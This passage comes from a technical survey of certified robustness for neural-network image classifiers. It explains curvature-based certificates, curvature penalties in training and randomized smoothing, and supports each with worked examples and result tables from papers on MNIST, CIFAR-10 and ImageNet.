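The 2018 version assumed that M was finite but gave no way to bound it for a network. The 2020 version of Sinha and colleagues supplies a formula. Each layer j contributes the norm of its weight matrix, a Lipschitz constant aⱼ for its activation and a Lipschitz constant bⱼ for the activation's derivative. For the sigmoid these two constants are 1/4 and 1/10, and for ELU with α = 1 both are 1. Let Aⱼ be the product of the weight norms and the activation constants a up to layer j. With L layers, the Jacobian of the network's output has a Lipschitz constant of at most

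B = A_L · (b₁A₁/a₁² + … + b_L·A_L/a_L²),

and the input-gradient constant of the classification loss is at most √2·B + A_L².

The formula multiplies worst cases across layers, so the bound grows quickly with depth. If every layer uses ELU and has a weight matrix of norm 2, the bound is about 222 for three layers and about 4 million for ten. With matrices of norm 1, the ten-layer bound is only about 15. Sinha and colleagues describe their bound as potentially "prohibitively loose for deep architectures" and acknowledge that a γ large enough to satisfy it may give little robustness in practice.

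### How the experiments chose γ

The experiments with neural networks satisfied the condition to very different degrees. All of them used squared distance as the cost, so the inner problem is concave whenever the loss's curvature stays below 2γ.

| Experiment | What the adversary moves | γ | 2γ | Status of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, ELU | points in the plane | 2 | 4 | reported to hold over the training data |
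| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | pixels | 0.37 | 0.74 | reported to hold for 98% of training examples |
| MNIST, stronger adversary | pixels | 0.18 | 0.37 | fails for over 10% of examples |
| Stanford Dogs, final layers | image features | 100,000 | 200,000 | satisfied by a proved bound of 822.5 |
| Stanford Dogs, whole network | pixels | 1 | 2 | no useful bound |

The synthetic task was to separate points near the origin from points farther out, using a network with hidden layers of four and two neurons. About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so a robust boundary should lie farther out. The method moved the boundary outwards with both ReLU and ELU activations, but the boundary was evenly round only with ELU. The certificate was almost exact near the robustness level reached in training.

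For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers and ELU activations. They set γ to 0.04 times 9.21, the average length of an image vector, rather than deriving it from a bound on M. They compared their method with ordinary training and three other kinds of adversarial training, using matched perturbation sizes. All five networks classified more than 99% of clean test images correctly, and the network trained with the new method resisted small attacks best. Against large attacks, it did worse than networks trained to resist changes of up to a fixed amount in every pixel.

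The 98% figure is weaker evidence than a proof. The paper suggests checking the condition approximately by computing the loss's Hessian for each training example, which can miss higher curvature elsewhere, including at points that gradient ascent might need to cross. Even if the figure is accurate, it leaves 2% of the examples without a guarantee, while the certificate averages φ_γ over all examples.

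The Stanford Dogs experiment came closest to satisfying the condition with a deep network. The task was to assign photographs to 120 breeds, using 2,000 training images and a ResNet-50 network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The bound for the whole network was useless even with smooth activations, so Sinha and colleagues kept ResNet-50 fixed as a feature extractor. They trained a small ELU classifier on its 100,352 output features, scaled between 0 and 1. The adversary perturbed these features rather than the photographs.

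For the small classifier, the formula gave 822.5, so any γ above about 411 would have sufficed, but the value used was more than 240 times as large. The distance the adversary moves to its best point equals the length of the loss gradient there divided by 2γ, so a gradient of length 1 would give a move of only 0.000005 across all the features together. A guarantee about features also gives little assurance about changes to pixels, because ResNet-50 may turn a small change in the photograph into a large change in its features.

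In a separate run, they trained all of ResNet-50 against pixel changes with γ = 1. The method was competitive with other kinds of adversarial training, but the result is purely empirical. They did not prove the condition for a deep network with perturbed pixels in any of their experiments.

The paper also applied the idea to balancing a pole on a cart, where the adversary perturbs the physical state that follows each action. Over 1,000 trials capped at 400 steps, the robust controller kept a heavier pole up for 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for the ordinary one. Under stronger gravity, the averages were 398.5 and 189.8. The controller was a table of values, not a neural network, so the experiment does not test the condition for networks. The reward, e^(−|angle|), also has a kink when the pole is upright, and no finite γ can remove the non-convexity there.

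### Later responses to the condition

Some later researchers tried to make the constant easier to bound. Singla and Feizi computed curvature bounds for smooth networks, and *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* used noise to obtain a known constant. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues instead dropped the condition that γ be large enough to guarantee that the inner problem is concave. They argue that such a γ keeps adversarial examples so close to the training examples that robust training becomes almost the same as ordinary training, and that useful values of γ make the inner problem non-concave.

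They give a two-dimensional example of what can go wrong when the condition isn't met. The loss has two peaks, of heights 200 and 500, and γ is 3. The loss's input-gradient constant is about 1,000, so the condition requires γ to exceed about 500. Gradient ascent from (−1, 1) climbs the lower peak and stops at a penalised loss of about 126, while ascent from (1, −1) climbs the higher peak. If the first point had moved to where the second ascent stopped, its penalised loss would have been about 415. A certificate based on the first search would therefore understate φ_γ by at least 289.

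Their multi-start method exploits this by sharing results across a batch. It runs gradient ascent from every example, lets each example switch to whichever endpoint in the batch gives it the highest penalised loss, and repeats from the new positions. A second method trains an input-convex network alongside the classifier and uses the gradient of that network to move the examples. This ensures that the adversary could not have reached the same set of perturbed points with a smaller total penalty by matching them to different originals. That condition is necessary for the best adversary but not sufficient.

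On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, and allowed changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5. A network with ordinary training had 0.2% accuracy under attack. Plain gradient ascent, the 2018 approach without its condition, gave 48.9%, and two methods that add randomness to the adversary through an entropy term gave 49.6% and 50.4%. The new multi-start and input-convex methods reached 54.5% and 57.7%, but both took about three times as long to run as plain gradient ascent.

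These accuracies were measured against particular attacks and are not certified bounds. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for any positive γ, the probability that the multi-start method comes within any chosen tolerance of the best adversary approaches 1 as the batch grows. But for a finite batch, every value the method finds is only a lower bound on φ_γ, and the certificate needs an upper bound.

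## The first provable curvature bounds (2019–2020)

Sinha and colleagues' guarantee requires an upper bound on curvature at every input, but their 2018 paper gave none for neural networks. Soon afterwards, two groups trained image classifiers to have low curvature near the training examples, but only estimated that curvature. In 2020, Singla and Feizi proved upper bounds that hold at every input. They used the bounds to certify predictions on perturbed test inputs and trained networks to keep the bounds small.

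### Penalising an estimate

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured the eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian before and after adversarial training, and found that they fell sharply. To test whether low curvature itself makes a network robust, they trained networks with a direct penalty on it, a method they call CURE. It adds to the loss a multiple of

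‖∇ℓ(x + s·z) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where x is a training example, s is a small step length and z is a unit vector that follows the signs of the gradient's entries. The penalty takes two backward passes per example, against about ten for a strong adversary. On CIFAR-10, an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. The same network kept 36.3% after CURE and 43.7% after adversarial training.

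The penalty can miss large curvature even at the training example. Suppose the loss is x₁ + 50·x₂² and the example is at the origin. The gradient there is (1, 0), and a step in that direction doesn't change the gradient, so the penalty is zero. But the Hessian has norm 100, and moving 0.2 along x₂ raises the loss by 2. This case is unlucky because the gradient is perpendicular to the direction of greatest curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the two are usually roughly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it.

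They also derive a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify x. It has the same form as the curvature radius, with the largest Hessian eigenvalue at x in place of M. The bound assumes that the loss is exactly quadratic around x. The curvature of a real network's loss could be much higher a short distance away, so the formula doesn't guarantee robustness for such a network.

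Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest error of the loss's linear approximation within the allowed perturbations:

maximum over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

Knowing this maximum would provide a guarantee, because the loss can change by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| plus the maximum. But training estimates it with a few steps of gradient ascent, which gives only a lower bound.

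Both papers tested their networks only with attacks. When Qin and colleagues retested a published CURE network, its accuracy was 39.76% under a weak attack and 37.57% under their strongest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left provable robustness to future work.

### Where the curvature comes from

Affine layers have no curvature, so all of a network's curvature comes from its activation functions. Singla and Feizi turn this observation into an exact formula. Let h be the difference between two class scores, as before, and let a neuron's pre-activation be the value that enters its activation function σ. For a network with L layers, of which L − 1 are hidden,

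Hessian of h = B₁ᵀD₁B₁ + B₂ᵀD₂B₂ + … + B_(L−1)ᵀD_(L−1)B_(L−1).

Each hidden layer k contributes one term. B_k is the Jacobian of the layer's pre-activations with respect to the input, so it describes how a small change in the input affects them. D_k is a diagonal matrix with one diagonal entry per neuron. Each entry is the product of σ″ at the neuron's pre-activation, which measures how sharply the activation function curves there, and the derivative of h with respect to the neuron's output.

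For the single neuron tanh(x₁ + 2x₂), B₁ is the row (1, 2) and D₁ is the second derivative of tanh. The formula then gives the Hessian computed earlier, a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4).

### Two layers need only an eigenvalue

For a two-layer network, the formula reduces to the sum described earlier,

Hessian of h = Σ c_j · σ″(z_j) · w_j w_jᵀ,

where w_j is neuron j's weight vector, c_j is its weight in h and z_j is its pre-activation. Only the factors σ″(z_j) depend on the input. They stay between −0.770 and 0.770 for tanh, between −0.096 and 0.096 for sigmoid, and between 0 and 0.25 for softplus.

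Singla and Feizi replace each σ″(z_j) with whichever of its extreme values maximizes c_j·σ″(z_j), and call the resulting matrix P. The opposite extremes give a matrix N. Since w_j w_jᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, raising its coefficient never lowers the curvature in any direction. The curvature of h therefore lies between those of N and P at every input and in every direction.

M is therefore at most the larger of P's greatest eigenvalue and the absolute value of N's least eigenvalue. For tanh and sigmoid, N is −P, so one eigenvalue computation is enough, while softplus needs two.

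For h = tanh(x₁) − tanh(x₁ + x₂), the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and P is 0.770 times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The largest eigenvalue of P is about 2.02. The bound is exact for h because the curvature reaches this value at x = (−0.66, 1.32), where the pre-activations are −0.66 and 0.66 and the second derivative of tanh has its maximum magnitude at both.

### When the two-layer bound is exact

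The exactness in this example is an instance of a more general consequence of the theorem, which is derived here and is not among the paper's stated results. The impossible combinations of second derivatives mentioned earlier cannot arise if the hidden weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The equations w_j·x + b_j = z_j then have a solution x for every choice of pre-activations. Some input therefore puts all the neurons at the required extremes at once, and the bound equals M. (With softplus, σ″ approaches 0 without reaching it, so the curvature comes arbitrarily close to the bound.)

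Linear independence requires at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, and without it the bound can be loose. The one-input function tanh(x) − tanh(x + 0.1) has two neurons that nearly cancel, and its true M is about 0.20. The bound is 1.54 because it is calculated as if the two neurons could bend in opposite directions. Singla and Feizi's networks for handwritten digits have 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer and only 784 inputs, so the eigenvalue bound may not be exact for them.

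For two-layer networks with independent weight vectors, then, M takes polynomial time to compute to any desired accuracy, but L_f is NP-hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux's hardness proof covers these networks because the first layer in their construction can produce every combination of pre-activations, which is equivalent to independence, and only one output is ever nonzero.

Their construction uses ReLU, but the hardness result also applies to tanh. The proof maximises the gradient's length over all combinations of slopes between 0 and 1. A tanh neuron's slope can take any value above 0 up to 1, so if the weight vectors are linearly independent, the gradient's length reaches or approaches the same maximum. Froese and colleagues later proved NP-hardness for two-layer ReLU networks under every L_p distance. Their stronger result, for networks with few inputs d, needs more neurons than inputs.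 With linearly independent weight vectors there are at most d neurons, so an algorithm could try all the on–off patterns, of which there are at most 2^d.

The two problems differ because terms in the gradient can cancel. In the example above, the gradient is s₁·(1, 0) − s₂·(1, 1), where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. Its length is 1 when (s₁, s₂) = (1, 0), √2 when (s₁, s₂) = (0, 1), and 1 when both slopes are 1. Whether a neuron lengthens the gradient therefore depends on the other neurons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the Hessian, each neuron's best setting does not depend on the others.

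The hardness of L_f for tanh networks also provides one of the two steps missing from the earlier construction t·g(x). The other step is the multiplication by t. Two-layer networks with independent weight vectors cannot provide it unless P = NP, because their M is easy to compute.

### What a third layer changes

With a second hidden layer, σ″ is no longer the only part of the formula that depends on the input. B₂ equals W₂·S·W₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the first two weight matrices and S is a diagonal matrix of the first layer's slopes, which vary with the input. The derivative of h with respect to a first-layer neuron also depends on slopes in later layers and can be positive at one input and negative at another, so there is no fixed c_j whose sign determines which extreme of σ″ to use.

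Singla and Feizi therefore fall back on norms. Let α be the largest slope of the activation function and β the largest absolute value of its second derivative. Their bound for a network of any depth is

M ≤ β · (r₁²·s₁ + r₂²·s₂ + … + r_(L−1)²·s_(L−1)).

The number r_k is an upper bound on the norm of B_k. It starts at r₁ = ‖W₁‖, and each further layer multiplies it by α‖W_k‖, so it is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant of the first k layers. The number s_k is an upper bound on the derivative of h with respect to any neuron in layer k. To compute it, the method replaces every entry of the later weight matrices with its absolute value, multiplies these matrices with a factor α for each activation layer in between, and takes the largest entry of the product.

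The calculation is fast, but the bound loses accuracy at every step. Because the factors r_k are squared, any looseness in the product of norms is squared too. The formula also adds the layers' largest curvatures as if they all occurred at one input and in one direction. It even combines values that a single neuron can't have at the same time, since the slope of tanh is greatest at zero, where its second derivative is zero.

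The function tanh(tanh(x)) shows this last effect alone. It is a three-layer network with one neuron in each hidden layer and all weights equal to 1, so the norms do not loosen the bound. The bound is still 1.54, while the largest second derivative is about 1.04.

Sinha and colleagues published a formula for M the same year. It has a similar sum over layers, with norms of the later matrices in place of s_k. In 2024, Entesari and colleagues improved on Singla and Feizi's bound by composing bounds layer by layer.

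### Turning the bound into a certificate

Once there is a proved bound K on M, the closed-form radius already gives a certificate. Singla and Feizi compute one that can be larger. Let x₀ be an input at which h is positive. The closest point on the decision boundary between the two classes minimises ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to h(x) = 0. The boundary of a deep network can have a complicated shape, so this problem is hard to solve directly. Their method replaces the constraint with a price η ≥ 0:

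d(η) = minimum over x of [½‖x − x₀‖² + η·h(x)].

On the boundary, h is zero, so the expression in brackets is half the squared distance from x₀. The minimum over all x is at most the minimum over the boundary, so the distance to the boundary is at least √(2·d(η)) whenever d(η) is positive.

This lower bound is useful only if the minimum can be found. The distance term curves upwards by 1 in every direction, and η·h curves downwards by at most η·K. For η ≤ 1/K, the sum is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. Sinha and colleagues used the same technique when they made γ exceed M, but applied it to the loss rather than a margin.

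The algorithm tries up to 30 values of η by repeated halving and takes up to 20 gradient steps for each. With the best η, √(2·d(η)) is at least the closed-form radius for the same K. The paper defines its certificate as the distance from x₀ to the minimising point. That distance is also safe, but it is smaller than √(2·d(η)) unless the minimising point lies on the boundary.

If the minimising point does lie on the boundary, it is provably the closest boundary point, and the certificate equals the true distance. This happens when the price needed to reach that point is at most 1/K. At the closest boundary point x*, the displacement from x₀ equals −η·∇h(x*), so the condition is

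distance to the boundary × K ≤ length of ∇h(x*).

For h = tanh(10x), K is 77 and the gradient at the boundary is 10, so the method finds the boundary exactly from any point within 0.13 of it. From x₀ = 0.05, it certifies the full distance of 0.05, while the closed-form radius is 0.048. From x₀ = 0.5, the condition fails, and the largest permitted Lagrange multiplier, 1/77, gives a lower bound of 0.16, the same as the closed form.

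The proof assumes that the numerical steps have converged. The matrix norms in K come from 25 rounds of power iteration, which approaches a norm from below. Stopping the gradient descent early gives a value above the true minimum. Either error could make the certified radius too large.

### Training with the bound as a penalty

Ordinary training can produce a network with an enormous K, so Singla and Feizi add a multiple of K to the training loss. Backpropagation can differentiate K because it consists of absolute values, matrix products and norms. The derivative of a matrix's norm is the matrix uvᵀ, where v is the unit vector that the matrix stretches most and u is the unit vector in the direction to which the matrix maps v. The weights change little between training steps, so one round of power iteration per step keeps u and v up to date.

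They usually combine the penalty with adversarial training. To find the worst perturbation of length at most ρ, they weight the distance term instead of h and minimise h(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²), which is convex for η ≥ K. If the solution is exactly ρ away from x₀, it provably gives the worst perturbation allowed.

The next table shows how the penalty affects sigmoid networks trained this way on MNIST. The measured curvature is the largest Hessian eigenvalue found on test images, and the proved bound is K. Both are averaged over pairs of classes. The bounds come from the norm formula, even those for two-layer networks.

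| Layers | Penalty weight | Measured curvature | Proved bound K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 19.2 | 3,295 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 87 | 343,582 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 |

In the four-layer network, the penalty cut the measured curvature by a factor of about 50 and the proved bound by a factor of about 34,000. The ratio of the bound to the measured curvature fell from about 3,900 to 6. Most of the improvement in the bound therefore came from training the network to have weights for which the norm formula is much tighter, rather than from lower curvature at the test images.

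The penalty had just as large an effect on certificates. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius exceeds a chosen size. For a four-layer sigmoid network without adversarial training, the penalty raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 0% to 89.61%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 98.39% to 97.41%. With both the penalty and adversarial training, certified accuracy was 93.41%, and the network classified 94.65% of images correctly under an actual attack of the same size. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so the certified figure is at most 1.24 percentage points too low at this radius.

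A smaller K also makes it easier to meet the condition for finding the closest boundary point. Singla and Feizi report how often they could prove that they had found it:

| Layers | Penalty weight | Ordinary accuracy | Closest point proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.77% | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.52% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 98.22% | 0.01% |
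| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 19.53% |

With these penalties, they also found the provably worst perturbation of length 0.5 for every image in networks with two, three and four layers. Without a penalty, they found it for 5.05% of images in the two-layer case and for none in the deeper networks.

### Comparison with other certified training in 2020

The paper's main comparison is at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, about a sixth of the length of an average MNIST image vector. It compares against CROWN-IBP, which passes a range of possible values for each neuron through the network, and COAP, which encloses the possible outputs in a convex set. Singla and Feizi describe both as interval-based. The table gives the better result of the two at each depth.

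| Layers | Certified, curvature training | Certified, interval-based | Ordinary accuracy, curvature training | Ordinary accuracy, interval-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.79% | 44.96% | 98.68% | 89.49% |
| 3 | 57.78% | 44.74% | 97.43% | 87.77% |
| 4 | 53.19% | 44.66% | 95.60% | 90.17% |

Curvature training did better on both measures at every depth, but its lead in certified accuracy shrank from about 25 percentage points with two layers to 8.5 with four. The deeper networks also needed a heavier penalty. With a weight of 0.01, which worked well for two layers, the four-layer network reached 6.25% certified accuracy, compared with 53.19% at 0.07. At the smaller radius of 0.5, the leads were about 3 to 4 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, curvature training again led at radius 1.58, by 1.5 to 6 points.

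These certificates cover only the class with the second-highest score, although another class's boundary may be closer. The runner-up's boundary is probably the nearest in most cases. In one two-layer network, the average certificate over 150 images was 1.55 against the runner-up, 2.00 against a random class and 2.41 against the lowest-scoring class. But these averages don't show that the runner-up is nearest for every image, so the certified accuracies may be somewhat too high. The paper adjusts for this when it compares curvature training with randomised smoothing, a method that adds noise to inputs, but mentions no such adjustment for the interval-based methods.

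The curvature certificate also depends heavily on this kind of training. On a four-layer sigmoid network with standard training, it averaged 0.0045, while CROWN, an older certificate based on bounds on slopes, averaged 0.195. With the penalty and adversarial training, the curvature certificate's average rose to 1.06 and CROWN's to only 0.40. The method is therefore of little use on a deep network already trained in the standard way.

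For ReLU networks, where the Hessian isn't useful, Singla and Feizi give a separate method that works only for two-layer networks. Within a ball around the input, it replaces each ReLU with a quadratic function that bounds it from above or below, depending on the sign of its output weight. This gives one quadratic lower bound on h. The distance to the points where a quadratic equals zero can be computed efficiently even when the quadratic isn't convex. The average certificate was 0.59, against 0.50 for the ReLU version of CROWN.

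All the networks were fully connected, a design that performs poorly on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, the four-layer network trained with the penalty but without adversarial training classified 48.28% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 21.07%, and its accuracy under an attack of that size was 40.10%.

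## Adding noise to inputs makes the constant known (2019–2020)

Every upper bound so far is computed from a network's weights and tends to get looser with depth. Averaging the network's output over random input noise gives a curvature bound that depends only on the size of the noise. This bound applies to the averaged function, not the network itself.

### A vote under noise

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to each input coordinate.

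Let p be the probability that the base classifier picks the winning class A under noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation of the test input shorter than

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In practice, Cohen and colleagues use 1 − p as an upper bound on p_B, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.8 certifies a radius of 0.42, and a share of 0.99 certifies 1.16.

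The proof shows that, among all base classifiers with vote share p for A at x, the share falls fastest for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the input's movement. After a move of length r, its share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because this classifier's vote switches at that distance. Earlier guarantees for the same kind of vote gave smaller radii.

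*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same result as a Lipschitz bound. The function Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so the radius is again margin / L_f, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the margin.

### A curvature bound that ignores the network

Let f(x) be 1 if the base classifier assigns x to class A and 0 otherwise, and let g(x) be the average of f(x + ε) over the noise ε. Then g is the vote share as a function of the input:

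g(x) = ∫ f(y) · (noise density at y − x) dy.

The input x appears only in the noise density, so g can be differentiated by differentiating the density, without differentiating f. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that this works for derivatives of every order. So g is smooth even if the base classifier f uses ReLU or outputs only labels, which change abruptly at every decision boundary.

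The bound on the Hessian of g follows in a few lines. Choose a direction v of length one, and let Z = v·ε/σ, which is a standard normal variable. Differentiating the density twice along v gives

second derivative of g along v = (1/σ²) · average of f(x + ε)·(Z² − 1).

Since f lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest if f is 1 wherever Z² exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere. With φ as the standard normal density, its value is then

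2 · ∫₁^∞ (z² − 1)·φ(z) dz = 2φ(1) ≈ 0.484,

because (z² − 1)·φ(z) is the derivative of −z·φ(z). The opposite choice of f gives −0.484, since Z² − 1 averages to zero. The norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest curvature in any direction, in absolute value, so

M ≤ 2φ(1)/σ² ≈ 0.484/σ².

The same argument with one derivative bounds the Lipschitz constant of g by φ(0)/σ, or about 0.399/σ.

| Noise σ | Bound on M | Bound on L_g | ImageNet accuracy of the smoothed classifier |
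|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.74 | 1.60 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 0.80 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 44% |

The bounds hold for any number of inputs, any architecture and any weights. The last column, from the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, shows the downside of a smaller constant. More noise flattens the function but also obscures the image.

Without assumptions about the base classifier, 0.484/σ² is also the best possible constant. A classifier that picks A only within σ of a hyperplane through x attains this value at x. A classifier with a single linear boundary reaches only half of it.

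*Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) gives a similar bound for many kinds of noise. The second derivative along each coordinate is at most the function's maximum times the integral of |q″|, divided by σ², where q is the noise density for σ = 1. For Gaussian noise this integral is 0.968, twice the constant above. The smaller constant is enough for a function between 0 and 1, because in the worst case only the positive or only the negative part of q″ contributes. The paper's bound on the whole Hessian adds up the entries in a row, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The Gaussian bound above doesn't grow this way, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction.

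Knowing M also lets us choose a γ that meets the condition in Sinha and colleagues' method. If a loss lies between 0 and 1 and the noise has σ = 0.25, any γ above 7.74 makes the adversary's problem concave when the penalty is γ times half the squared distance. The adversary then has to attack the loss averaged over the noise.

### What the noise does not provide

The bound says nothing about the curvature of the original network, and neither does the certificate. Suppose that a one-input base classifier picks class B within 0.001 of x and class A everywhere else. With σ = 0.25, A gets about 99.7% of the votes, and the certified radius is about 0.68. The smoothed classifier is right to answer A throughout that interval, but the base classifier answers B at x itself. Anyone who deploys the base network without the noise loses the guarantee. (Noise added to the parameters or to the training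 examples serves a different purpose, protection against altered training data.)

The vote share p is an average over infinitely many noisy inputs. Neural networks have no usable formula for this average, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to count its votes. They then compute a lower confidence bound on p from the count and put it into the radius formula. For each image, the chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1%.

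Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network, so the full test set of 10,000 images takes about 42 hours. An ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds with ResNet-50. Prediction without certification took only 0.15 seconds per photograph with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the true winner but can push the vote towards a tie, causing more abstentions.

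Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the confidence bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A million unanimous votes raise the radius to just 4.35σ.

Despite these drawbacks, smoothing was the only certified defence anyone had made work on full-resolution ImageNet by 2019. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones poorly. They certified correct predictions for 49% of test photographs at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value by its full range of 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each.

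### Adding the gradient to the certificate

The radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) does not depend on the slope of g at x, but a small gradient there should allow a larger radius, as with the earlier curvature radius. In 2020, Levine and colleagues and Mohapatra and colleagues independently derived the largest Euclidean radius that can be proved from p and the length of the gradient of g at x.

The worst base classifier is now a slab. It picks A between two parallel flat boundaries and another class outside them. If the boundaries lie at distances w₁σ and w₂σ from x, measured along one axis with a sign, they must satisfy

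Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p and φ(w₂) − φ(w₁) = σ·(length of the gradient).

The certified radius is σr, where r solves Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½. If the gradient has the greatest length possible for p, the slab becomes a half-space and the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p). If the gradient is zero, x lies midway between the slab's boundaries.

The next table gives the radius in units of σ when the gradient is zero, the most favourable case. The third column uses the earlier closed-form radius with M = 0.484/σ² and margin p − ½.

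| Vote share p | From p alone | From the curvature constant | From p and the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.58 |

The curvature constant alone works well for close votes and badly for lopsided ones. The radius it certifies can't exceed 1.44σ, because the margin is at most one half. The combined certificate avoids this limit by using the fact that a function near its maximum of 1 can't curve sharply downwards.

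Even with a zero gradient, the combined certificate extends the radius by only 11% at p = 0.99. Levine and colleagues explain why with the slab. The gradient can be zero when the opposing votes form two balanced groups on opposite sides of x, and moving towards one group still brings the input close to half of those votes. The radius is therefore close to what a standard certificate would give if half of the opposing votes disappeared. They call this a "fundamental negative result" because the certificate is tight, so no proof can certify a larger radius from the same two numbers.

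### Estimating the gradient's length

The gradient of g must also be estimated from samples, for example by averaging the base network's gradient over noisy inputs. This fails for a classifier that outputs only labels, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It is also unreliable for a network with continuous outputs. Levine and colleagues give an example in which one component of the gradient equals 2N with probability 1/(2N) and is otherwise zero. Its average is 1, but N samples will all be zero more than half the time. Excluding such cases requires a bound on the base network's own Lipschitz constant, which smoothing was meant to make unnecessary.

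Both papers instead use the identity

gradient of g at x = average of ε·f(x + ε) / σ²,

which needs only the votes and the noise vectors that produced them. Estimating the whole gradient this way is impractical. Mohapatra and colleagues put the number of samples at 10 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet one. The Euclidean certificate needs only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer.

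Levine and colleagues group the samples into pairs. For each pair, they take the dot product of the two noise vectors if both votes went to A, and zero otherwise. The average of these values estimates σ⁴ times the squared length of the gradient. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Their formula implies that a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 inputs, needs about 27 million samples before the error bound falls to the largest possible value of the squared length, at which point the estimate is only starting to become informative. A 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph needs about 1.3 billion.

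Mohapatra and colleagues use the samples more efficiently. They subtract one half from each vote, average the weighted noise vectors within each of two separate batches, and take the dot product of the two averages. This pairs every sample in one batch with every sample in the other, so the number of samples needed grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. When the true gradient is zero, their formula with two batches of 100,000 on CIFAR-10 gives an upper bound on the gradient's length of about a tenth of the greatest possible value.

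### Gains on real images

Levine and colleagues tested the gradient certificate only on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Even there, they saw no significant increase in the radius until they used 10 million samples per image. With fewer samples, the certificate can be worse than the standard one because the permitted 0.1% chance of error must cover two estimates instead of one.

For larger images they developed dipole smoothing, which classifies both x + ε and x − ε for each noise vector ε. If neither point is classified as A, there are non-A regions on opposite sides of x, and a single perturbation can't move x towards both. For p = 0.8, the radius rises from 0.84σ to 0.90σ if the two classifications are independent, and to 1.27σ if non-A classifications always come in such pairs. The number of samples needed doesn't depend explicitly on the number of inputs.

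Levine and colleagues describe the improvements from dipole smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as modest. They were clearest with a million samples per image, and most of the improvement was on images whose certified radii were already small. Where the votes were unanimous, the radius fell slightly because dipole smoothing has only half as many independent samples. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, for example, it fell from 1.91 to 1.89.

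Mohapatra and colleagues tested their certificate on Cohen and colleagues' networks, using 200,000 samples per image for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. They too call the gain in certified accuracy for Euclidean perturbations "marginal" on CIFAR-10 and report similar findings on ImageNet.

Their gains were much larger for restricted attacks. The Euclidean radius depends on the worst direction, directly against the gradient, but the certificate extends farther in other directions. Certified accuracy rose significantly for attacks that change only the red channel of an image and for attacks limited by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For a linear base classifier, the certified region grows from a ball to the entire half-space on the correct side of the boundary.

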